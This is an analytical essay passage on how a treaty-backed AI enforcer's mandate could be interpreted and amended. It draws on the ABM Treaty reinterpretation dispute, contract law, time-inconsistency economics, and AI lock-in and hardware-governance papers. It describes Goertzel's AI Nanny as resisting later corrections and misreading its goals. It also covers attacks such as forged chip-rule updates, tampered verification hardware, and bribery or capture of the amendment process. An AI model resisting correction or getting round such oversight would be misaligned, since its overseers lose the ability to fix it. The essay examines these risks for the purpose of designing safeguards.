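- Agreed Statement D, one of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the treaty, covered future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. Specific limits on these would be subject to discussion and agreement between the two countries.

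In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find a defence against nuclear missiles, possibly including weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems using new physical concepts, and restricted only their deployment. This became known as the broad interpretation. The disagreement was quite narrow:

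| System | Traditional (narrow) interpretation | Broad interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile in space | No testing or deployment | No testing or deployment |
| Laser in space | No testing or deployment | Testing allowed, deployment only by agreement |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Testing allowed at agreed ranges, deployment only by agreement | Testing allowed at agreed ranges, deployment only by agreement |

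Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the main case for the broad interpretation. He argued that the list in Article II limited the definition to the kinds of components that existed in 1972, so Article V didn't apply to lasers and only Statement D did. According to a statement from the Congressional Record, in the CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), Statement D would be superfluous if the other articles already covered future systems. Supporters also pointed out that Soviet negotiators had resisted limits on future technology.

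Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, examined both cases and found the narrow one stronger. The word "currently" would be pointless if the list were complete. Statement D refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", so an ABM system could evidently use new technology. Statement D also served a purpose, because Article V didn't cover fixed land-based lasers.

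The negotiating record is less clear. In September 1971 the Americans dropped an explicit reference to future devices from what became Article V, after the Soviet negotiator Victor Karpov agreed that the Soviet wording covered "any type of present or future components". But Soviet negotiators kept objecting to limits on future systems that autumn. Harbour thinks they meant fixed land-based lasers, which were still under negotiation. That seems plausible, but it relies on inferring what they left unsaid. A senator later wrote in The New York Review of Books that each side had found support in the same secret record, and that consulting it had "resolved nothing".

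The administration was divided too. The day after McFarlane's interview, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze called the law ambiguous in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, and warned that reading sentences in isolation could backfire. The United States was accusing the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviets defended the radar by reading one exemption by itself, while the American accusation depended on reading that exemption in light of the whole treaty. If Washington read Statement D literally to permit its lasers, Moscow could justify keeping its radar with an equally literal reading of the exemption.

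Reagan settled on a compromise within a week. In the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), a directive dated 11 October, he called a broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept the programme within the restrictive one. He accepted that this would make the programme somewhat slower and more expensive, and left himself free to reconsider.

Congress did not want to leave that choice to him. The Senate voted 58 to 38 to ban spending on tests that broke the traditional, narrow interpretation (Northern Star, 1987, *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*), and a version of the ban became law. Harbour found that the administration never ran a test that violated its understanding of the narrow interpretation. In 1993 the Clinton administration declared that the narrow interpretation was correct regardless of the technology (Malamud,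 1993, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*). President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the treaty in 2002.

By 1987 the dispute was also about who may reinterpret a treaty. Senator Joseph Biden, who led much of the opposition, later described the dispute in *The Treaty Power* (1989), written with Ritch, a Senate aide. They recount that the administration came to argue that what a president's officials had told the Senate about a treaty bound later presidents only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it. Biden and Ritch were hardly neutral, but they noticed that senators rarely spell out a point that everybody accepts, so the points with the most agreement would be the easiest to reinterpret later. In 1988 the Senate approved another arms treaty on condition that presidents keep to the shared understanding of it.

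An enforcer's founders could make the same mistake. If everybody in 2030 assumes that "training" means adjusting a model's settings, the founders may not think to write that definition down.

The Soviet Union could protest the broad interpretation or leave the treaty, but Congress stopped the tests by refusing to fund them. A legislature could not stop a self-funding AI enforcer by withholding money.

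### When the enforcer reads its own rules

Critics asked Goertzel how anyone could specify the AI Nanny's goals precisely enough to keep it from misreading them, especially since it would resist later corrections. He calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His partial answer is that the Nanny would also have the goal of staying open-minded towards thoughtful critics. But he concedes that it could misread this goal too, and keep misapplying the others without listening to critics.

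The open-mindedness goal helps more if the Nanny's mistakes are independent. Goertzel lists six other goals. If the Nanny has an independent 10% chance of misreading each one, it has about a 47% chance of misreading at least one. Suppose the open-mindedness goal always leads to a correction unless the Nanny misreads that goal too, again with a 10% chance. The risk of a lasting mistake then falls to about 4.7%. But if a single flaw in the Nanny's design causes all the misreadings, it is likely to affect the open-mindedness goal too, and the risk may hardly fall.

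The Nanny would also decide who counts as thoughtful. If it is too strict, it will ignore good objections, and if it is too generous, a clever company may talk it out of a correct reading. Goertzel wants people to get a feel for such a system before they give it much power. Testers could give one copy a wrong reading of a goal and another copy the right one, then see whether people can argue each copy out of its reading. A good system would give up only the wrong reading. The test would provide useful evidence about accuracy and resistance to manipulation, but it wouldn't make the Nanny accountable, because nobody could overrule it.

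*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests something closer to a court. The founders would settle the disputes they could foresee, and a group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help would resolve later ambiguities. The paper leaves open who would appoint the group's members.

Human judges can publish reasons, answer questions and lose their jobs, so they are the most accountable option. They are also slow, and they may not understand the technology. A government could bribe or threaten them. A subtler risk is that they would probably learn the facts from the enforcer, which would have by far the best surveillance. If it described the company's notes as "an unauthorised training run", it would partly decide the case before the judges ruled.

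AI advisers would help the judges follow technical arguments. But if every adviser were a copy of the enforcer, the panel would mostly hear the enforcer's opinion repeated. Advisers built by different governments would be a better check, though if they disagreed, the judges might be no better able to decide. The night-watchman post also considers splitting the enforcer into three systems, one to decide what to do, one to verify that the decision is within the mandate, and one to act. This would help only if the verifying system didn't make the same mistakes as the deciding one.

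The post's other idea is to have the enforcer simulate a specified panel of people and follow whatever they would agree on. This would be fast enough to use before every intervention, and nobody could bribe or threaten the simulated members. The enforcer could also rerun the case with the evidence in a different order to see whether the verdict changed.

There is some evidence that AI can imitate individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model try to answer survey questions as each of them would. The model matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. AI has improved a lot since then, but predicting survey answers about existing opinions is much easier than predicting what nine people would agree on after arguing about an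 invention none of them had seen.

Founders could compare the simulation with the real panel. If the two agreed in all of 100 test cases, the founders could be about 95% confident that the simulation would disagree with the panel in fewer than 3% of similar cases. But the cases that need interpretation are mostly ones nobody expected, so they may not be similar to the test cases.

Accountability would be weaker too. If the enforcer destroyed a data centre because of a simulated vote, the real panel members could truthfully say they had never voted. Whoever chose the members or wrote the instructions for the simulation could also bias the result without anyone noticing. A simulated verdict seems most defensible as a stopgap, with a real panel reviewing it within a few weeks. Since that review couldn't reverse the destruction of a data centre, the stopgap should probably cover only a pause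 or an inspection.

### Agreeing now to accept a later decision

Contract lawyers have long dealt with agreements that outlive their assumptions. O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019) applies their methods to agreements that people make before advanced AI and want to keep afterwards. The main idea is that parties can bind themselves now to accept decisions made later with better information, within limits they set in advance. The paper describes five tools for this.

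An option is a right to accept an offer later. In one example, a landowner offers to sell for $5,000 and, for a further $100, promises to keep the offer open for 30 days. The buyer can use the time to learn more, but can only accept or decline the offer, not change it. A compute treaty could similarly include a finished annex on inference that either power could activate without the other's agreement. The negotiators would have to write the annex before they knew what inference could do.

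Impossibility doctrines excuse people from a contract when events overturn one of its basic assumptions. A shipowner needn't sail to a port where rebels threaten to sink every ship, but must still deliver the cargo if the closure of the Suez Canal makes the voyage 3,000 miles longer. Treaty law has a similar rule for fundamental changes of circumstances, though O'Keefe quotes a scholar who said that no country had ever relied on it successfully in court. An enforcer could do little with these doctrines, because they release people from old rules without extending those rules to new dangers.

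O'Keefe's third tool is to write a standard into the contract. Courts will enforce a standard if they have some way to judge whether a party met it. One court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because publishers have known customs. Another court refused to enforce a promise between an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal, because the court had no objective criteria for judging those efforts. A ban on "dangerous training" looks more like the "best efforts" promise, because AI developers have no settled custom about which training is dangerous.

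Parties can also promise to renegotiate. A 1994 model contract with Qatar required both sides to negotiate in good faith if new laws hurt the contractor, and to look for a solution that preserved the deal's "economic equilibrium". But talks can fail, and a party that has grown stronger since signing can demand better terms. O'Keefe suggests correcting for this in advance, for example by making the stronger party pay heavily if talks fail. It isn't clear who could collect that money from a country with the only superintelligence.

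The last tool is to let a third party decide. Big construction projects often have a dispute board, typically three neutral experts whom the parties choose at the start. Its rulings can be advisory, binding for the time being, binding unless somebody formally objects, or final. Temporarily binding rulings would suit the company with the notes, since a board could order it to stop while the powers decided whether to amend the treaty. O'Keefe cites legal advice against naming a particular expert in a contract, because that person may die or retire before a dispute arises. A simulated panel would avoid that problem, but its members' opinions might become as outdated as the rule.

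When O'Keefe published the report, a commenter worried that flexibility could make long-run outcomes worse. If advanced AI makes one group far more powerful than the rest, everybody else will want that group to keep its earlier promises, and flexible terms give it a way out. O'Keefe replied that the parties would be "settling" the details of an obligation, not changing it. This describes the law fairly, but a dominant group could still settle the details in its own favour.

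O'Keefe accepted that a powerful party might exploit flexibility, and that this risk is sometimes too great. His better argument is that flexibility may still be worthwhile if a fixed rule depends on an assumption that probably won't last, and if a strong enough procedure exists for settling the details later. A compute limit clearly meets the first condition, because it assumes that dangerous models need large training runs. The second is much harder to meet, because contract law relies on courts that are stronger than the parties, and there may be no such court after one party builds a superintelligence. A backstop enforcer could fill that role, but it would then be interpreting the limits on its own power.

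### When a bright line has become a standard

If the enforcer announces in January that operations used to accumulate notes will count towards the 10^24 limit, developers have a new bright-line rule and can do the arithmetic themselves. But if it waits until December and then judges whether the company's project was the sort of thing the treaty was meant to prevent, it is applying a standard, even though the text still contains a number. In the same way, a speed limit becomes a standard if the police enforce it only against driving they consider dangerous.

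The ABM Treaty had some of this trouble even under the narrow interpretation, which looks like a plain ban on testing missile defences in space. The ban applied only to ABM systems and their components, so somebody had to judge when a laser experiment had become a component. In 1987 the Federation of American Scientists noted that many planned SDI tests did involve components on a stricter reading of the treaty's terms. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, who had both helped negotiate the treaty, agreed that year that this was the real issue. They discussed a Soviet proposal to list the new technologies and set a numerical threshold for each, much as the treaty already did for radars. This would have turned the standard back into bright-line rules, which would presumably have needed updating too.

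An enforcer could also give advance rulings, as many tax authorities do. A company would describe its plan and get an answer that bound the enforcer. Secret projects wouldn't ask for a ruling, and an honest company that did might give away a valuable idea.

Another safeguard would let the enforcer use the treaty's purpose to decide what to inspect, but allow force only if the treaty's words, as people understood them beforehand, also forbid the project. The enforcer could then examine the company's notes and ask it to stop, but it couldn't attack until the powers had amended the treaty. That would protect people from force based on a creative reading of the mandate, but the company might finish the model before the powers agreed.

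## Why a power to amend can weaken the enforcer

Suppose a government secretly finishes a training run that a treaty plainly forbids. The enforcer's mandate requires it to destroy the model, but the government has hidden copies and threatens war. The treaty's members could amend the mandate to let the government keep the model under inspection. As an invented example, say the members would lose 10 units from an attack and 4 from the compromise. Once the model exists, the compromise is better for them. But if governments can predict this, more of them will train forbidden models, and the members will lose 4 units each time. If everybody had known that nobody could change the mandate, the government might never have started the training run, and the members would have lost nothing.

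Disarmament raises the same problem. A country that scraps its missiles because an enforcer has promised to protect it needs that promise to hold afterward, when its rivals have less reason to keep the promise in force.

### Promises that are best to make and tempting to break

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise that was the best one to make may no longer be best to keep once people have acted on it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even when a government has perfect information and everyone shares its goals. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government plans to build no dams there. But once the houses exist, building dams becomes the best remaining option. People who expect this will build the houses and get their dams. Patents have a similar problem.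 Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

In a simplified version of the mathematics, people first choose an action a, the government then chooses a policy p, and S measures how well things turn out. A government that decides after people have acted treats a as fixed, and picks the policy at which

∂S/∂p = 0

A government that could commit itself beforehand would also count the policy's effect on what people do in anticipation of it, and would pick the policy at which

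∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂a) × (da/dp) = 0

For an enforcer, the extra term is the value of deterrence. Once people have acted, the enforcer no longer counts that value, even if deterrence was the whole reason for the policy.

Kydland and Prescott, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this work, stress that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to fall into this trap. Founders therefore can't escape it by choosing wise and kind people to vote on amendments, because such people would probably vote for the compromise too. Kydland and Prescott suggest adopting simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and making the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. That exception would be awkward for an enforcer, because a hostile government with a finished superweapon is an emergency and also the case in which the temptation to give way is strongest.

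The argument concerns changes that respond to what people have already done in expectation of a policy, so it doesn't rule out other updates. If a treaty lowers its compute limit because training methods have improved, nobody gains by having broken the old limit. But an amendment that pardons a violator rewards the violation. Founders could allow the first kind of change and forbid the second, for example by ruling that no amendment may excuse an act that was illegal when it was committed.

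That rule would help, but a company that expects the limit to rise could still lawfully build an enormous data centre, then point out that leaving the chips idle would be wasteful. The data centre would be like the houses on the flood plain, and the voters may decide that raising the limit is now sensible.

### Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win

Some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain about the future. You can insure a house against lightning before a storm but not after lightning has struck it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to the United States and China, assuming that without an agreement one of them will gain a large enough lead in AI to take nearly everything.

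In its example, each country now controls 10 units of resources. The winner of the race would control 10,000 and the loser 1. Each country has a 50% chance of winning, and each values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. For such a country, the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed

10,000^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 100 units

An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much. But the agreement becomes harder to reach as one side gains an advantage. The table applies the same formula to other odds.

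| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Both sides would prefer an even split to the race as long as the stronger side's chance of winning was no more than about 92%. Above that, the stronger side would refuse an even split, and if it were certain of winning, it would have no reason to share anything.

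An amendment could undo an early bargain by reopening it once the odds are known. Suppose the two countries agree on an even split, but both expect that whichever pulls ahead will force through an amendment giving itself 9,000 units and the other 1,000. If each is equally likely to pull ahead, the agreement is worth about 3,000 units to each. If the winner could take everything but a single unit, the agreement would be worth about 100, which is no better than the race. The further an amendment could go, the more damage the power to amend does. A clause guaranteeing each side at least 1,000 units would preserve much of the bargain's value, even if everything else were open to change.

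The example depends a lot on what the two governments want. For a government that values every unit equally, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the even split. Leaders who wanted to shape the whole future around an ideology might think this way. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal. If each side put its own chance of winning at 95%, each would demand at least 6,310 units, but there are only 10,000 to share.

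There is also a strong case for waiting. Forethought worries that people would make enormous decisions before they were wise enough to make them. It suggests that an impartial judge, perhaps an AI model that both parties chose in advance, could void a deal if somebody had seriously misjudged it given what was knowable at the time. Regretting the outcome would not be enough. This distinction is useful for an enforcer's mandate because it lets people correct a mistake without letting the winner of a race cancel the bargain for having won. But it would be hard to apply, because the winner would insist that it had misjudged the odds from the start, and the judge would have to reconstruct what both sides could have known decades earlier.

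### How long a mandate could last

Early bargains are worth more if they last, and AI could make them last much longer than any government has. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that institutions run by AI could probably preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that people can reliably give it the goals they intend. One of their examples is that such an institution could enforce a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

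The first step is to keep the goals from being garbled. Computers can do this by storing several copies and going with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping the copies far apart makes it less likely that one earthquake or similar disaster will damage them all.

The next step is to keep the AI faithful to the goals as it learns. When a new situation arises, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original AI, tell it the relevant facts and ask for its judgement. It could brief several copies differently, in case one briefing was slanted, and have them discuss the answer. It could also use the copies to check the AI systems that do the daily work. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to calling up the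 ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the American constitution.

Finnveden and his co-authors are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution could avoid surprises by stopping technological progress. They are less sure they have identified every way an AI's goals could drift. Still, rivals who doubt that a treaty will survive the next election would find even a century of this reliability valuable.

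But these methods preserve mistakes just as well. For example, Forethought's nightwatchmen, which would travel with every probe to other stars, might enforce property rights under a code that treats digital minds as property. If people later concluded that such minds were conscious and had rights, a nightwatchman with a frozen code would keep enforcing their owners' property rights. Comparing five perfect copies of the code would not reveal the mistake, because all five would contain it.

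In the past, bad institutions have usually broken up eventually. Finnveden and his co-authors list foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion as causes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war. A backstop enforcer could remove most of these causes. It might prevent invasions and could defeat any rebellion, and an AI doesn't die of old age. Forethought's lock-in paper therefore considers an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making new arrangements for global governance explicitly temporary, so that they expire instead of relying on amendment.

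Leaving one approved process for changing the mandate is sensible, but then anyone who wants to change it, for good or bad reasons, has to use that process.

### The amendment procedure as a target

Forethought sees this dilemma in the nightwatchmen it describes, which would accept updates from legitimate authorities, but doesn't resolve it. It is glad that no past government could lock in a legal code forever, but warns that if the code were too easy to update, rogue actors might "simply alter the code in undesired ways".

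Forethought's paper on early bargains explains that the contest to control an enforcer would be fierce because one strong enough to make its threats believable would be the biggest prize in world politics. Forethought thinks this may matter much less for an AI that the rival powers design together, because its motivations could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. That seems right about attempts to corrupt the AI directly. But if one of its verified motivations is to obey properly approved amendments, an attacker can control the AI by taking over the approval process, without tampering with the AI itself.

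The simplest attack is a forged update. A series of 2025 reports describes a system for AI chips that would have to withstand one. Each chip would contain a small processor that enforces rules about how people use the chip, and a tamper-proof case would protect the processor. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set and update the rules, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would accept an update only if enough of the named parties had approved it.

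Suppose five governments each hold a secret digital key for approving updates, and thieves have an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The thieves then have about a 0.9% chance of forging an update that needs three keys, and a one in 100,000 chance of forging one that needs all five. But governments can also lose keys, perhaps in a war. If the chance of losing each key is also 10%, there is a 41% chance that nobody can ever update the chips again under a five-key rule, compared with 0.9% under a three-key rule.

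An attacker might also tamper with the hardware that checks the keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each chip two processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the chip if the two disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly loosen the rules. However, either might be able to shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

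A successful forgery could be permanent, because an update can also change how the chips accept future updates. An attacker who got control for one day could make every later update require the attacker's approval.

Distance would make this worse for the nightwatchmen. If voters on Earth discovered a forged update ten years after somebody sent it, their correction would reach every colony about ten years after the forgery did, and by then the nightwatchmen might have orders to ignore it. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all of space and time to be well below one. It mentions billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each, so if systems failed independently, each would need less than one chance in a million billion of ever failing. With a shared update procedure, failures wouldn't be independent. Using different designs of nightwatchman might protect against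 a shared software bug, but not against an update that all of them were supposed to obey.

Attackers who can bribe the voters don't need to forge anything. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and knowing little about shares, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A government in a debt crisis might sell its vote on an enforcer's mandate in the same way, particularly if the enforcer had never yet intervened and the vote seemed to have no practical use. A secret ballot would make votes harder to buy because buyers couldn't check how a government had voted, but its citizens couldn't check either.

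The narrow rules that make an enforcer acceptable also make coercion hard to prevent. An enforcer that acts only against invasions and weapons of mass destruction will do nothing if a large power threatens a small one with a trade embargo to control its vote. The night-watchman post would forbid extortion, but this is one of the vaguest duties on its list. So founders may have to choose between leaving voters open to bullying and letting the enforcer supervise ordinary diplomacy.

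Finally, voters may keep their votes but become too dependent on someone else to use them freely. Suppose five governments control the mandate, and after twenty years most of them depend on one AI company for tax revenue, defence and advice. That company could then get its amendment passed without openly bribing or threatening anyone, and the procedure would look unchanged. The enforcer could gain influence in the same way if voters relied on it for information about which dangers it needed new powers to stop.

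### Is rigid law better while a technology is young?

One economic model seems directly relevant to this choice. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Immordino and colleagues, 2012) compares a rigid legal system, which sets a law before anyone knows whether a new technology will arrive, with a flexible one, which sets the law afterwards. In the model, rigid law can be better at an early stage of a technology, flexible law is better at an intermediate stage, and the two are equally good once the technology is mature.

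In the model, a company invests in research, and success gives it a more productive technology. Both the old technology and the new one may harm the public, for example by starting fires or causing pollution. A lax law lets companies do more harm, but it also lowers their production costs and makes research more profitable, so they are more likely to develop the new technology.

These invented numbers fit the model. The law's laxity is 1 if it is strict and 2 if it is lax. Public welfare is laxity times the net value of the technology in use, which is negative if harm outweighs benefit. The new technology has a 90% chance of arriving if the company expects a lax law for it, and a 45% chance if the company expects a strict one.

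| Stage | Net value of old technology | Net value of new technology | Welfare with flexible law | Welfare with the best rigid law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −10 | −2 | −6.4 | −5.6 |
| Intermediate | −10 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Mature | 2 | 10 | 18.4 | 18.4 |

At the early stage, flexible lawmakers would always choose the strict law after the research, because both technologies do more harm than good. The company expects this and invests little, so the worse technology probably stays in use. Rigid lawmakers can promise a lax law and keep the promise, which doubles the chance of replacing the worse technology. At the intermediate stage, flexible lawmakers would choose a lax law for the new technology anyway, so they don't need to promise one, and they can still be strict if the research fails.

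In this model, rigid law has an advantage because it makes a promise to be lenient with innovators credible. A backstop enforcer needs a credible threat to stop them, so the model doesn't show that a mandate for AI should be rigid just because the technology is young.

The model also assumes that innovation makes people better off. Anderlini and colleagues note that their main result reverses if innovation makes people worse off. Flexible law is then as good as rigid law at the early stage and remains better at the intermediate one, while rigid law is at least as good at the mature stage. For example, if the old technology has a net value of 10 and the new one a net value of 2, flexible lawmakers would be lax with either. The new technology would probably arrive, and average welfare would be 5.6. A permanently strict law would discourage the research and raise average welfare to 6.4. The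 case of harmful innovation is much closer to an enforcer's situation, and it supports an entrenched ban when people would be tempted to tolerate a harmful technology once they had it.

For a catastrophic technology, though, the choice between rigid and flexible law hardly matters in this model. If the new technology has a net value of −1,000, flexible law scores −439 and the best rigid law scores −444.5. Both results are terrible because even a strict law leaves a 45% chance of the invention. A way to prevent the invention would help, but the model doesn't include one. The model also assumes that flexible lawmakers can still regulate the technology after it arrives, but there may be no lawmakers left to do so if someone has built a superintelligence that nobody can control.

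Two of the model's other assumptions fit an enforcer badly. One is that lawmakers always want what is best for the public, so nobody can capture the flexible system. The other is that courts enforce every law perfectly. Dropping the first would count against flexible law, while dropping the second might count against either flexible or fixed law, since lawbreakers can ignore an old rule as well as a new one.

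A result in an earlier version of the work (Anderlini, Felli and colleagues, 2011) may be more useful. In that version, rigid lawmakers can change the law afterwards if they pay a price. At the early stage, a moderate price can be better than either free change or no change. In the first row of the table, suppose lawmakers promise a lax law and must pay 5 units to change it. If the research succeeds, a strict law would save only 2 units, so they keep their promise. If it fails, a strict law would save 10, so they pay and switch. Average welfare rises to −5.1, compared with −5.6 when nobody can change the law and −6.4 when changing it is free.

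An ideal amendment procedure would be difficult enough to protect promises from small temptations, but not so difficult that it blocks a badly needed correction. Unfortunately, the largest temptations could be worth more to an enforcer's voters than the largest corrections. Making amendments difficult enough to deter a superpower from taking over the world might also deter everybody from fixing a compute limit.

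### Fifty years with a frozen or an amendable rule

The overall choice comes down to comparing two risks. Suppose a frozen rule has a 2% chance each year of failing disastrously because it has gone out of date. If the risk in each year is r, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is

1 − (1 − r)^50

An amendable rule can keep up with technology better than a fixed one, but someone might gain control of the amendment procedure. The table uses invented figures for the risks of outdated rules and of such a takeover.

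| Rule | Yearly risk from obsolescence | Yearly risk from capture | Total yearly risk | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2% | 0% | 2% | 64% |
| Amendable, capture unlikely | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 30% |
| Amendable, capture likely | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% | 80% |

The amendable rule is safer as long as the yearly risk of capture stays below 1.5%. Nobody knows how to estimate that risk for an institution that has never existed, and a difference of two or three percentage points is enough to make the best option the worst.

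A frozen rule's risk would probably rise over time, because the rule would fit well at first and then less well. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.08% and rises by the same amount every year. The total over 50 years is still about 64%, but for the first eight years the frozen rule is safer than even the better amendable one. If founders froze the rule for those eight years and then allowed amendments, the total risk would be about 28%, compared with 30% if they allowed amendments from the start. If capture were likely, the frozen rule would be at least as safe as the amendable one for forty years.

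A waiting period like this could suit a ban on engineered pathogens, because the ban's basic purpose isn't going to change within a decade. It would be a poor fit for a compute limit, since better training methods could use up a hundredfold safety margin in two to four years.

The table also treats all failures as equally bad. A missed pathogen might kill millions of people but leave the survivors free to write a better rule, while a tyrant who controlled the enforcer might rule forever. But a missed superintelligence might kill everyone, whereas people may be able to bargain with a tyrant. The more someone fears permanent tyranny relative to extinction, the more they should accept a greater risk of outdated rules to reduce the risk of capture.

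### Safeguards on the power to amend

The founders could entrench the mandate's purpose, such as preventing anyone from building an uncontrolled superintelligence, and leave the technical details easier to change. But someone could then defeat the purpose by changing the details. Setting the compute limit at 10^30 FLOP, for example, would leave the treaty's stated purpose intact but permit every training run that anyone could afford. So the founders would also need to entrench a range within which the details can change, and accept that the range could go out of date.

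The rule for approving updates needs the same protection, or attackers will change it first. Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline set of rules for AI chips that would serve as both a fallback and a bill of rights, along with rules about what future rules may contain. Limits on the enforcer itself are probably the best candidates for such a baseline, because triggers based on measurements of technology go out of date much sooner. A ban on helping one party win an election, for example, will still make sense when today's chips are obsolete.

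Founders could also require a delay before any change takes effect. Kydland and Prescott suggest two years for new rules on taxes and the money supply, which would make it almost impossible to use a rule change to exploit decisions people have just made. With the same delay, a government that had finished a forbidden model would have to survive two years of enforcement before a pardon could help it. The delay would also give people time to discover a forgery or expose a bribe. It could work even across galaxies, because a nightwatchman in Andromeda that waited a hundred years before applying an update would also receive any correction that voters on Earth sent within that century.

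But a compute limit can go badly out of date in two years. Developers would also know a ban was coming and could rush to finish before it began. A long delay therefore makes most sense for amendments that loosen a limit or give the enforcer more power, while new restrictions on developers could take effect quickly but provisionally.

Another safeguard is to require separate bodies to approve an amendment. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each of two bodies, the chance of capturing both is 1%. If capturing one gives the attacker a 50% chance of capturing the other, the chance of capturing both is 5%. Two councils of ambassadors from the same governments would therefore add very little protection. A body of governments and a body of scientists might be better, though many scientists depend on governments for funding.

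The fresh copies of the original AI that Finnveden and his co-authors describe could also check whether an amendment fits the founders' intentions, and nobody could bribe or threaten them. This would help catch forged or dishonest changes, but it would be a poor way to judge moral progress, because the founders' intentions may be what people want to correct. Such an AI might reasonably have the power to delay an amendment and explain its objections to the public, but not to veto it.

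Changes could also be reversible. Aarne and Petrie discuss giving updates limited lifetimes, so that a bad update lapses unless the approvers renew it. An attacker would then have to keep control of the procedure instead of gaining it only once. The founders could also let a minority restore the previous rule during an amendment's first few years, in case voters discover that they were deceived.

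Repealing an amendment doesn't undo everything that happened while it was in force. If a limit is loosened for a year, somebody may train a dangerous model in that time, and restoring the limit won't delete the copies. The enforcer can't rebuild the data centres it destroyed or revive the people it killed. An amendment may also weaken the people who would want to reverse it. If it allows one country to arm while the others stay disarmed, the others may keep the legal right to restore the old rule but lose any means of insisting on it. Protection against such changes has to come before the amendment takes effect.

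All these safeguards slow down good amendments as well as bad ones. Suppose that together they prevent four-fifths of captures but raise the risk from obsolescence from 0.5% to 1% a year. If capture was likely without them, they cut the 50-year risk from 80% to 54%, which is also below the frozen rule's 64%. If capture was already unlikely, they raise the 50-year risk from 30% to 41%.
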